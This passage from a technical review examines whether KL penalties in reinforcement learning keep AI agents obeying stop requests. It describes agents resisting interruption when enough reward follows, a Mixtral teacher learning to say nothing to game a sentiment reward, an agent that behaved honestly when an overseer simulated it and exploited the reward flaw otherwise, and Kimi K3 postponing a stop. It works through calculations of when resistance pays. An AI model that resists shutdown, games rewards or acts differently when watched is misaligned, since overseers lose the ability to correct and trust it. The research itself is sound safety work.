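If all this adds Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

Nothing that happens before E can change this ratio, since the two programs have predicted the same things all along. Every program has such a twin. So when E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking from now on, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. Taking logarithms,

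KL(reward-seeking policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2,

which is about 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms that makes the bound about twice as loose, but still true.)

This bound doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave. It would be the same even if they would never do what the reward-seeking policy does.

The limit on the KL divergence from switching to reward-seeking is also the same whether the policy takes a thousand actions or a billion. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the size of a 125-character program, the limit is 693 nats. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would then deduct at most about 69 units of reward, once. A deduction of that size would outweigh anything a coding agent could gain by switching if its reward for the current task is at most 1. But if its reward counts every task over a long working life, switching is worthwhile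 once the total gain exceeds 69 units.

Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. Such an agent could imitate the reference for as long as necessary, without adding any KL divergence, and save its whole KL budget for the first suitable event. The theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists within the budget. But an agent that found the best policy within the budget would collect at least as much reward as that policy, and Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is a sign of something bad.

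### Why more data barely helps

The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound either, so a longer record of trusted behaviour can help only by including more of the simple events, so that those still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. The recent one is presumably more complicated, though perhaps not by much.

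They prove that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "the step count reaches T". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple T ahead.

A small calculation shows why the proposition matters in practice, even though it allows the simplest T to be very far away. Suppose an agent has a billion steps of experience, which is a little under 2^30. The step count will reach 2^30 soon and 2^31 after slightly more than doubling, and writing down either exponent takes about five bits plus some fixed overhead. After a billion billion steps, the next exponent takes about six bits plus the same overhead. A billionfold increase in data therefore adds roughly one bit, which raises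 the divergence from the reference that misbehaving requires by only 0.69 nats.

A real neural network is unlikely to assign much probability to people changing character at step 2^31. Self-driving cars are a more realistic analogy, because their developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite having huge datasets.

### A first interruption of an unfamiliar kind

Cohen and colleagues don't discuss stop requests, so the following example applies their argument to deference. Suppose the trusted programmers received thousands of typed messages telling them to stop, and obeyed every one. An agent is trained with an imitation of these programmers as its reference policy. It then receives a kind of stop signal that isn't in the data, perhaps from another AI system to which the operator has delegated authority, or through a new hardware channel. The agent can tell that the signal is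 genuine.

The imitator's data includes people obeying typed messages, but not people responding to this signal. A program that obeys typed messages but keeps working after the new signal therefore fits the data perfectly. This program is also much shorter than the twins in the theorem because it needs no code to search for a plan. The agent is already working and only has to continue. If describing the exception takes seven extra bits, the program has about 1/128 of the weight of the one without the exception.

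Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of resisting a familiar typed interruption and a 1% chance of carrying on after an unfamiliar signal. At β = 0.1 and a reward gain of 1 for continuing, the trained policy could nearly always obey the typed interruption but almost never the unfamiliar signal. Tests that use only typed messages wouldn't reveal the difference.

However, a good imitator would still expect people to stop, because "stop whenever someone with authority says so" is a shorter rule than the same rule with an exception. The argument sets a minimum on the weight an imitator gives the exception, but doesn't show that the exception is likely. How much more than the minimum a real model gives it is an empirical question. The exception also loses weight quickly once the data include a few cases of people obeying the new signal. Developers could therefore add examples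 of every kind of interruption they can think of, though this would leave out the kinds they don't anticipate.

Shutdown is still an awkward case for imitation, because people get told to stop working but can't be switched off and restarted the next morning. The imitator therefore has no human example of shutdown to copy and must extrapolate from looser analogies.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real language model. Their reference was the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which predicts text. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, whose lines came from Mixtral. Each time the student replied, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

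At first they tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible beside it, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then built a KL budget for the whole conversation into the agent's network. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. (They discarded one of the four because that agent had learned much less than the others.)

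With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use so few tokens that a conversation can fit a great many of them, and the rewards add up. Most of the KL divergence came from the agent's first few turns. Once a conversation contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit more of them in, which likewise added divergence only once. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all of the allowed divergence to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

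Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens while keeping the total divergence budget fixed, which halved the permitted divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token. The same advice applies to long agent sessions, where one early departure from the reference can affect everything that follows.

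GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. In each pair of figures below, the more heavily optimised agent comes first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler, as the theory predicts. But with a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 conversations, whether or not the reference is an imitation. To tell whether imitation matters here, we would need to compare the probability Mixtral gives to a silent teacher with the probability of one in the real conversations it learned from. Cohen and colleagues couldn't measure the second probability. They guess, reasonably,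 that fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

In the theory, reward-seeking behaviour is easy to adopt because "maximise the reward" is a short description. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for unrelated reasons, so the experiment supports the claim that training amplifies simple behaviour but doesn't test why high-reward behaviour should be simple. The experiment also contained no unprecedented event or interruption.

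One reader of Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial images, where a tiny change to a picture fools a classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. "The teacher never spoke" and "the operator said stop and the agent carried on" would both be strange summaries, so this might help a little. But the divergence from the same imitation can't be larger for a summary than for the full text, so the extra penalty would work mainly by giving more weight to the behaviour in the summary. If the imitation wrongly assigns a fairly high probability to carrying on, it will also assign a fairly high probability to summaries that describe it.

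### How much carries over to real references

The imitator in the theorem is impossible to build because it averages over every computable model. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that the results still matter because Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if something goes wrong with it, we should be wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

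Current networks may have a different fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) concerns learned references whose predictive variance collapses away from the demonstrations, which makes them overconfident where they have the least data. A reference that is overconfident about stopping at an unfamiliar signal protects deference very well, but one that is overconfident about carrying on makes the penalty hold the agent to the wrong behaviour.

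Two of the same researchers also defend imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a terrible imitator. They also reject the argument that, because "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", imitators will slip into optimal behaviour, since a model that predicts human choices in most contexts and optimal ones in a few special contexts would be a "curiously cumbersome" account of the data.

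The twins in the theorem are cumbersome in this way, but the two papers are consistent because the theorem holds even if the twins have only a tiny weight. An imitator that acts on its own predictions would follow a twin with a probability of around 2^−Δ, which is almost never when Δ is 1,000 bits. Reinforcement learning makes that tiny weight dangerous because it can make rare behavior common if that behavior earns reward. So a developer who finds that the reference behaves well on its own has learned little about what a policy trained from it could do.

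Ordinary training probably doesn't search as thoroughly as the theorem assumes. The agent in the theorem plans over its whole lifetime and can wait years for an opening, whereas most language models learn from many short episodes, each with its own penalty. A commenter on the launch of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies idealised agents of this type, makes a related objection. The commenter says developers have settled on pretraining plus episodic reinforcement learning, partly because people can judge the reward for a short episode fairly easily, and that it isn't clear that systems trained this way come to resemble the idealised agent. For example, a coding agent that never encountered an unprecedented interruption in training was never rewarded for saving up its divergence from the reference for one, so its response to one depends on how its training generalises. This objection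 weakens the claim that an agent will wait for a chance to diverge more than it weakens the simpler claim that the reference may be a poor guide to unfamiliar interruptions.

The most important objection for deference is that the usual reference in RLHF already follows instructions, and its developers may have deliberately included stop requests in its training. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that all cutting-edge language models are regularised to a purely predictive base policy.

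How much this helps depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation. It teaches the model to predict better examples, but it uses the same loss, which still tolerates small probabilities on things the examples never contain. If the reference has been through reinforcement learning that rewarded stopping, it is no longer a pure predictor, and training has pushed directly against resistance, but only where resistance occurred in the samples. A response that the model gives one time in a million will probably never come up in training, and neither will a kind of interruption that the developers didn't think of. A reference trained to defer therefore answers much of the worry about familiar stop requests, but the worry remains for unfamiliar ones to the extent that deference fails to generalise.

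### A reference that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious, "pessimistic" one. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its candidate models, so one suspect model is enough to give an action some probability. The pessimistic imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human demonstrator to choose.

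Suppose three top models of equal weight assign probabilities of 0%, 0.5% and 2% to carrying on after an unfamiliar stop signal, and the rest to stopping. The ordinary imitator averages these to 0.8%, so a policy that always carries on has a divergence of only 4.8 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to each action, so it carries on 0% of the time, stops 98% of the time and asks for help the remaining 2%. Any policy with a finite divergence from it therefore never carries on.

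If the true model of the trusted people is among the top models, the minimum probability those models assign to any action can't be higher than its true probability. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the trusted people, so a KL budget that limits the first also limits the second. This guarantee fixes the problem in the coin example. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when w = 1% and α = 0.01%.

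Cohen and colleagues replace the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". This suits interruption well, because an agent that is unsure about a stop signal asks for help instead of acting, and so has in effect paused. But someone has to be there to answer, and an agent that asks too often is of little use.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step has a finite expected value. But in the worst case, with two actions and the values of w and α above, their bound would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 4.8 quadrillion steps. It asked far less often in a toy example, where it stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and had about half a million models to choose from. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000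 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client ever quit.

The method also assumes that the true model is in the collection, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is unrealistic in many settings. Designers have to choose α without knowing w. The imitator's guarantee that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely holds only if an action has the same consequences whoever chose it, which is not the case when an operator shuts down machines but not people.

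The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models as a stand-in for the top set, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the serious possibilities. AIXI Labs hopes to bring conservative agents of this kind to real language models, but thinks it could plausibly succeed only if there is somewhat more time and alignment turns out to be easy. The scheme also sacrifices some ability. As one reader pointed out, we might happily reward an AI for curing malaria through steps unlike anything a person would do, but a strict version of the scheme could forbid those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach aims at "decently-superhuman performance" and may give up any performance beyond that.

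A related method runs on existing models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several models, assuming that s of them are safe without knowing which. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes each model's probability of giving that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

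Suppose two models resist a stop request 0.1% of the time and a third always resists. Picking a model at random would lead to resistance 33% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 10, consensus sampling resists about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 0.1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues haven't combined the method with reinforcement learning, so it isn't yet a replacement for the reference in a KL penalty. The method also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same responses. This is easy when the choice is between stopping and carrying on, but on a long piece of text two benign models may overlap so little that the algorithm mostly abstains.

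## The case that reward can outweigh the penalty

Suppose the reference policy resists one stop request in a thousand, as the trusted people would. A policy trained from it can still resist nearly every time if continuing brings enough reward, because the KL penalty for ignoring one request has an upper limit, while the reward for the work that follows can keep growing.

### One penalty against many rewards

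In a hypothetical example, an agent works through a long queue of support tickets and earns 0.01 units of reward per step. With N steps left, its operator tells it to stop. It earns nothing more if it stops and another 0.01N if it continues. The penalty coefficient β is 0.1.

A policy that always ignores this request diverges from the reference by ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, at that point, so the penalty deducts 0.69 units of reward. If the agent then handles ordinary tickets as the reference would after ignoring a request, it adds no more divergence, much as the silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment added almost none after its first few turns. The deduction therefore stays at 0.69 however many steps remain, while the reward for carrying on passes 0.69 at about 69 steps.

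The two-action rule gives the trained policy's chance of resisting:

| Steps remaining | Reward for carrying on | Trained policy resists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 60 | 0.60 | 29% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 80 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 96% |
| 200 | 2.00 | 99.9998% |

This agent would almost always stop if a tester interrupted it near the end of its queue, but hardly ever if the interruption came near the beginning.

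Making the reference a thousand times more reliable only moves the even point from 69 steps to 138. The even point rises in proportion to β, but preserving deference in a session with 10,000 steps left would take a β of about 14.5. With β that high, training would make behavior that earns one more unit of reward only 1.07 times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the agent would barely learn.

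The calculation assumes that some training sessions contained stop requests and that work done after those requests still earned reward. It also assumes that training finds the best policy, which real training may not do.

### What changes the balance

Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every step of delay. The reward for carrying on then can't exceed 0.01/(1 − γ), however long the queue is. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 1, and resistance still becomes the more likely choice once the queue reaches about 117 steps. With γ = 0.98 the limit is 0.5, and the probability of resistance never rises above 13%. But a reward 100 steps away then counts for only 13% of its value, so this discount is poorly suited to training an agent for long tasks.

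A cap on the session's total reward also stops the incentive from growing with length. At β = 0.1, a cap of 1 is still too high, since a gain of 1 already produces 96% resistance. Shrinking every reward to fit under the cap has the same effect as raising β. Cutting off the reward once the total reaches the cap is more useful, because an agent that has already earned the maximum loses no reward by stopping.

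The coding agent's reward is also capped, but its incentive is the opposite. Stopping gives up its chance of success, which is often highest when the work is almost done. Such an agent might stop readily at the start of a task but resist when only one command remains. Kimi K3 fit this pattern when it postponed stopping with its fix complete but unsubmitted, although we can't tell from one run why it did so.

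Repeating the request can make the penalty apply each time the agent ignores it, rather than only once. Suppose that every ten steps the operator asks the ticket agent to stop, and the reference policy ignores each request independently with probability 0.1%. Ignoring a request then gains the agent only ten more steps, worth 0.1 units of reward. The trained policy ignores each request about 0.27% of the time, however long the queue is.

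This again depends on the model's responses to successive requests being independent, which is doubtful when the model can read its earlier disobedience in the transcript. If the reference policy has a 50% chance of ignoring each later request once it has ignored one, the trained policy becomes more likely than not to ignore the first request when about 180 steps remain. If that chance is 90%, the threshold is about 80 steps, hardly better than with a single request. An operator might recover some of the benefit of repeated requests by deleting the ignored request from the transcript before sending another.

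### Rewards with heavy tails

The ticket agent's reward is small and steady. Kwa and colleagues studied rewards that are occasionally enormous, for which the penalty fails in a different way.

A reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · Pr(reward > x) tends to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise the reward is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and financial returns are an example of heavy tails.

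Suppose the reference's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, so that it averages 1.5. Now pick a high threshold t, and let a new policy exceed it with probability 100/t while otherwise behaving like the reference. Whatever the threshold, this adds about 150 to the expected reward. The divergence depends on t:

| Threshold | Reference exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | KL(π‖π₀), in nats |
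|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | once in 10¹² | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1 million | once in 10¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.0031 |
| 100 million | once in 10²⁴ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 |

From each row to the next, the new policy's chance of exceeding the threshold falls a hundredfold, while the logarithm of the ratio of that chance to the reference's rises by less than half. The divergence is roughly the chance multiplied by the logarithm, so it shrinks towards zero. If the reference's reward had an exponential tail instead, with probability e^(−x) of exceeding x, the same change would produce a divergence of about 100 nats in every row, and any policy that added 100 to the expected reward would have a divergence of at least about 95 nats.

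The general theorem holds for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average: some policy exceeds any chosen level of expected reward at a divergence below any chosen limit. Kwa and colleagues extend it to language models by treating each new token as an action and assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. Raising β doesn't help in principle. The constant Z in the exact solution is the reference's average of exp(r/β), and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists. (A model with a limited context has only finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking its reward has a maximum. The result matters when the reward follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.)

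A high reward would be harmless if it reflected something people wanted. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true utility plus an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, all the extra reward can come from the error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

The result reverses when utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit. The best policy's utility then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. A small divergence also allows only a small gain in reward. When the reward is normally distributed, a formula in Monteiro Paes and colleagues limits the gain at a divergence of d nats to √(2d) standard deviations, which is 0.14 standard deviations at 0.01 nats.

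The independence condition is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where utility follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high reward then selects for large errors and doesn't raise utility above about 1. They suspect that some dependence between error and utility explains why earlier researchers saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, even though reward models look light-tailed.

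When the policy is asked to stop, the reward's error depends on whether the response obeys, because disobedient responses are the ones scored too highly. The favourable theorem therefore gives no assurance of deference, however light the tails are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking when the models' errors are unbiased. Averaging wouldn't help here if all the models scored only the finished task, because they would all make the same error.

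### What the tests of reward models found

To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model had written.

The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier, though another statistical test was consistent with light tails. The Llama text is the more relevant sample because a real reference policy generates sentences, not random tokens.

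Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.2, while the chat model averaged 0.3. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 units of reward and, as noted earlier, add more than 13 nats of divergence from the reference policy. So much divergence for so little reward is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart.

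This is decent evidence about two small models from several years ago, but weaker evidence about rewards in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Both models score how much people would like a response, whereas an agent's reward might be a profit or a count of completed jobs. In Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades stocks, clipping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid very large losses.

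### Rare, extreme departures

Heavy tails are a narrower threat to deference than long queues. The ticket agent comes to ignore nearly every early request, and its divergence from the reference at each one is 6.9 nats, which a developer could measure. By contrast, if the reference resists 0.1% of the time and the trained policy's divergence at stop requests is only 0.0031 nats, the two-outcome bound limits resistance to about 0.44%.

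Such a policy can stop almost every time and still resist in the few cases where resisting earns an extremely large reward. A trading agent might obey every order to halt except during a market crash, when its position could make or lose a fortune. The operator would probably care more about that one halt than about all the others. If the agent resists once in 10,000 interruptions, a thousand tests have about a 10% chance of catching it.

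Training might not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow large, which could at least be measured. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, an agent chooses the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. At a fixed divergence, it does best by making the exploits more extreme and letting quality fall.

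### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers would replace the KL penalty with something stricter, but no replacement has caught on widely. Lambert reports that KL divergence from a reference was still the most popular choice in RLHF as of 2026, and that many alternatives disappear by the next model in the same line of research.

The KL penalty is mild for rare actions because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, averaging π(y)/π₀(y) over the trained policy's responses and subtracting 1. If the reference policy resists 0.1% of the time, a policy that always resists has a chi-squared divergence of 999.

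Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, developed a training method around this measure. A model that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons can drift towards responses the data hardly cover, where the learned reward is unreliable, and they prove that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards run from 0 to R, the best policy under their penalty makes no response more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β).

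They didn't study stop requests, but the two-action case is easy to solve. With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence (the half is their convention), the trained policy resists with probability

ε′ = ε + ε(1 − ε) · Δ/β,

until this reaches 1. Resistance now grows in proportion to the reward gained, where under the KL penalty its odds grow exponentially. For the ticket agent, again at β = 0.1:

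| Steps remaining | Resists under KL penalty | Resists under chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 96% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 10% |
| 5,000 | about 100% | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 100% |

The even point moves from 69 steps to about 5,000, which is a large improvement for a change of formula. It is still a postponement, because the incentive keeps growing with the work left. At 10,000 steps the agent never stops at all, whereas the KL penalty always leaves stopping some tiny probability. (Huang and colleagues' combined penalty does too.)

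The extra protection also limits how much training can strengthen rare skills. If the reference fixes a certain bug 10% of the time, and a fix earns a reward of 1, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 allows the trained policy to fix it every time. If the reference finds the fix once in a thousand attempts, the trained policy reaches only 1.1%, compared with 96% under KL. The penalty restrains rare good ideas in the same way as rare acts of disobedience. This may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants to make an agent more consistent at things it can already do.

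Huang and colleagues analyse single responses, but an agent's session is a chain of responses whose probability ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 actions is 5% more likely than under the reference policy, the whole session is about 10²¹ times more likely, although its log-ratio is a moderate 49. A chi-squared penalty on whole sessions would therefore prevent almost any learning. Developers would have to apply the penalty to each step instead, which is the assumption behind the table.

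The chi-squared penalty works well against heavy tails because the gain in expected reward can't exceed the reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The policy in the earlier table that needed only 0.0031 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove similar limits for Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared. Their theorem covers heavy tails that still shrink like exp(−x^θ) for some θ between 0 and 1. They too note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they artificially made the rewards heavy-tailed in one set of experiments.

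### Penalties on the states an agent visits

Ignoring a stop request is a single act followed by a long stretch of unauthorised work. A penalty on actions applies only to that act, whereas a penalty on states could apply to the whole stretch.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose this kind of penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the share of time each policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. In one of their examples, a simulated insulin controller has a flawed reward that favours saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, and this drift shows up in the occupancy measure.

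They also prove that, for a broad class of action penalties including KL and chi-squared, a higher penalised reward does not guarantee a better policy. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving from one state to another, where it stays permanently. The flawed reward favours the second state, although the true reward favours the first. Doubling the chance of moving barely changes the agent's actions but causes a lasting loss of true reward. Ignoring a stop request has much the same structure, because a small increase in its probability can also have lasting consequences.

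In the insulin simulation, the reference scored −72.6 thousand on the true reward, and an agent trained with no penalty scored −599 thousand. With the best KL penalty on actions, the agent scored −73.4 thousand, about the same as the reference. With the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy, it scored −47.6 thousand. Occupancy penalties also did best in the other three simulated control tasks. For a language model trained with RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues compared only penalties on actions. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL there (16.94 against 16.81, with a spread of 0.27 between the KL runs).

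An occupancy penalty looks very strong when applied to the ticket agent. If reward is averaged over the steps after the stop request, always resisting gains 0.01 per step but incurs a penalty of 0.69, because the agent spends all of its time in states the reference policy visits 0.1% of the time. The trained policy resists about 0.11% of the time, however many steps remain.

For language models, however, much of this advantage disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the state is the whole text so far, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between action distributions. The two penalties then differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this factor is 100, so switching to an occupancy penalty at β = 0.1 is the same as keeping the usual penalty and raising β to 10. That would protect deference, but it would restrict everything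 else the agent might learn just as strongly.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once developers train agents with tools, because the environment is then no longer predictable. But the penalties differ only if the state leaves something out, for example by recording the condition of the files and servers but not how they got that way. If the state is the full transcript, including whatever the tools returned, the probabilities of the tools' outputs are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio, however unpredictable the outputs are.

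The guarantee is also limited to policies that stay within states the reference sometimes visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that in other states nothing connects the training reward to the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. They train against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, but their guarantee has the same limit.

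An occupancy penalty could still help an agent that uses tools if the developer chose the right summary of its state, such as whether it is still issuing commands after an order to stop. The penalty would then add up for as long as the agent kept working after the order, without restricting how it handles tickets the rest of the time. But a developer who can detect this behavior during training could also subtract reward for it directly.

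## The case for training deference directly

The third view is that the training objective should directly penalize resistance to interruption, because developers can't count on a KL penalty to preserve one particular behaviour. The KL penalty treats all departures from the reference policy alike, whether the agent is learning a better way to fix bugs or learning to ignore its operator.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) objects that RLHF and similar methods merge every norm into one learned number, which does not guarantee that obeying the off switch will take priority over the task when the two conflict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a narrower point about models that learn to fool the checker scoring their answers. It argues that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

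### Subtracting reward for resistance

Suppose the developer deducts 1 unit whenever the ticket agent ignores a request, with the same reward, β and reference policy as before. The two-action rule still applies, with the gain from resisting reduced by 1. The agent still becomes more likely to resist than comply when the queue is long enough, but the threshold rises from 69 remaining steps to 169.

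Cancelling all reward for work done after the request works better. The gain from resisting is then zero however long the queue is, and the trained policy ignores requests exactly as often as the reference does. If the developer also keeps the deduction of 1, the share of requests ignored falls from one in a thousand to about one in 22 million.

No finite reward deduction brings the rate to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a version of this for entropy regularisation, which is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference picks every action equally often. Every action keeps some probability, but a large enough penalty on unsafe actions achieves any level of safety below 100%.

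All this assumes that the developer can detect resistance. It is easy to detect when an agent ignores a typed request, but much harder to detect when it steers a conversation so that nobody sends one. Several researchers have therefore tried to remove the agent's reason to resist, so that they don't have to list all the ways it might.

### How interruptions can teach avoidance

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody wanted to discourage the trips, but the robot's training treats the interruptions as part of the task. A robot that could disable its off switch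 might learn to do that instead.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic methods, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, Q-learning moves the relevant entry towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. If an operator forces the agent to do something else there, this target doesn't change, because it uses the best available action whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent really took, including a forced one. Where operators often intervene, that value is low, so Sarsa learns to keep away.

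Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it actually follows. Orseau and Armstrong make a small correction in Safe Sarsa, which updates the table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy when an operator forces an action. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow this exploration, the stop button must sometimes fail during learning. Under one schedule that the proofs permit, it could still fail 7% of the time after a million steps.

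Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method learns to resist interruption depends on the objective it satisfies in the long run, not on whether it is on-policy. They tested four methods in a small grid where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries out many policies and favours those that collect the most reward.

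In another of their tests, an overseer simulated the agent before letting it act, and blocked it if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to do honest work in the simulation and to exploit the flaw outside it.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a third test, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky that made its later actions erratic. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they also ignored the effect it would have on their actions.

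### What this means for policy-gradient training

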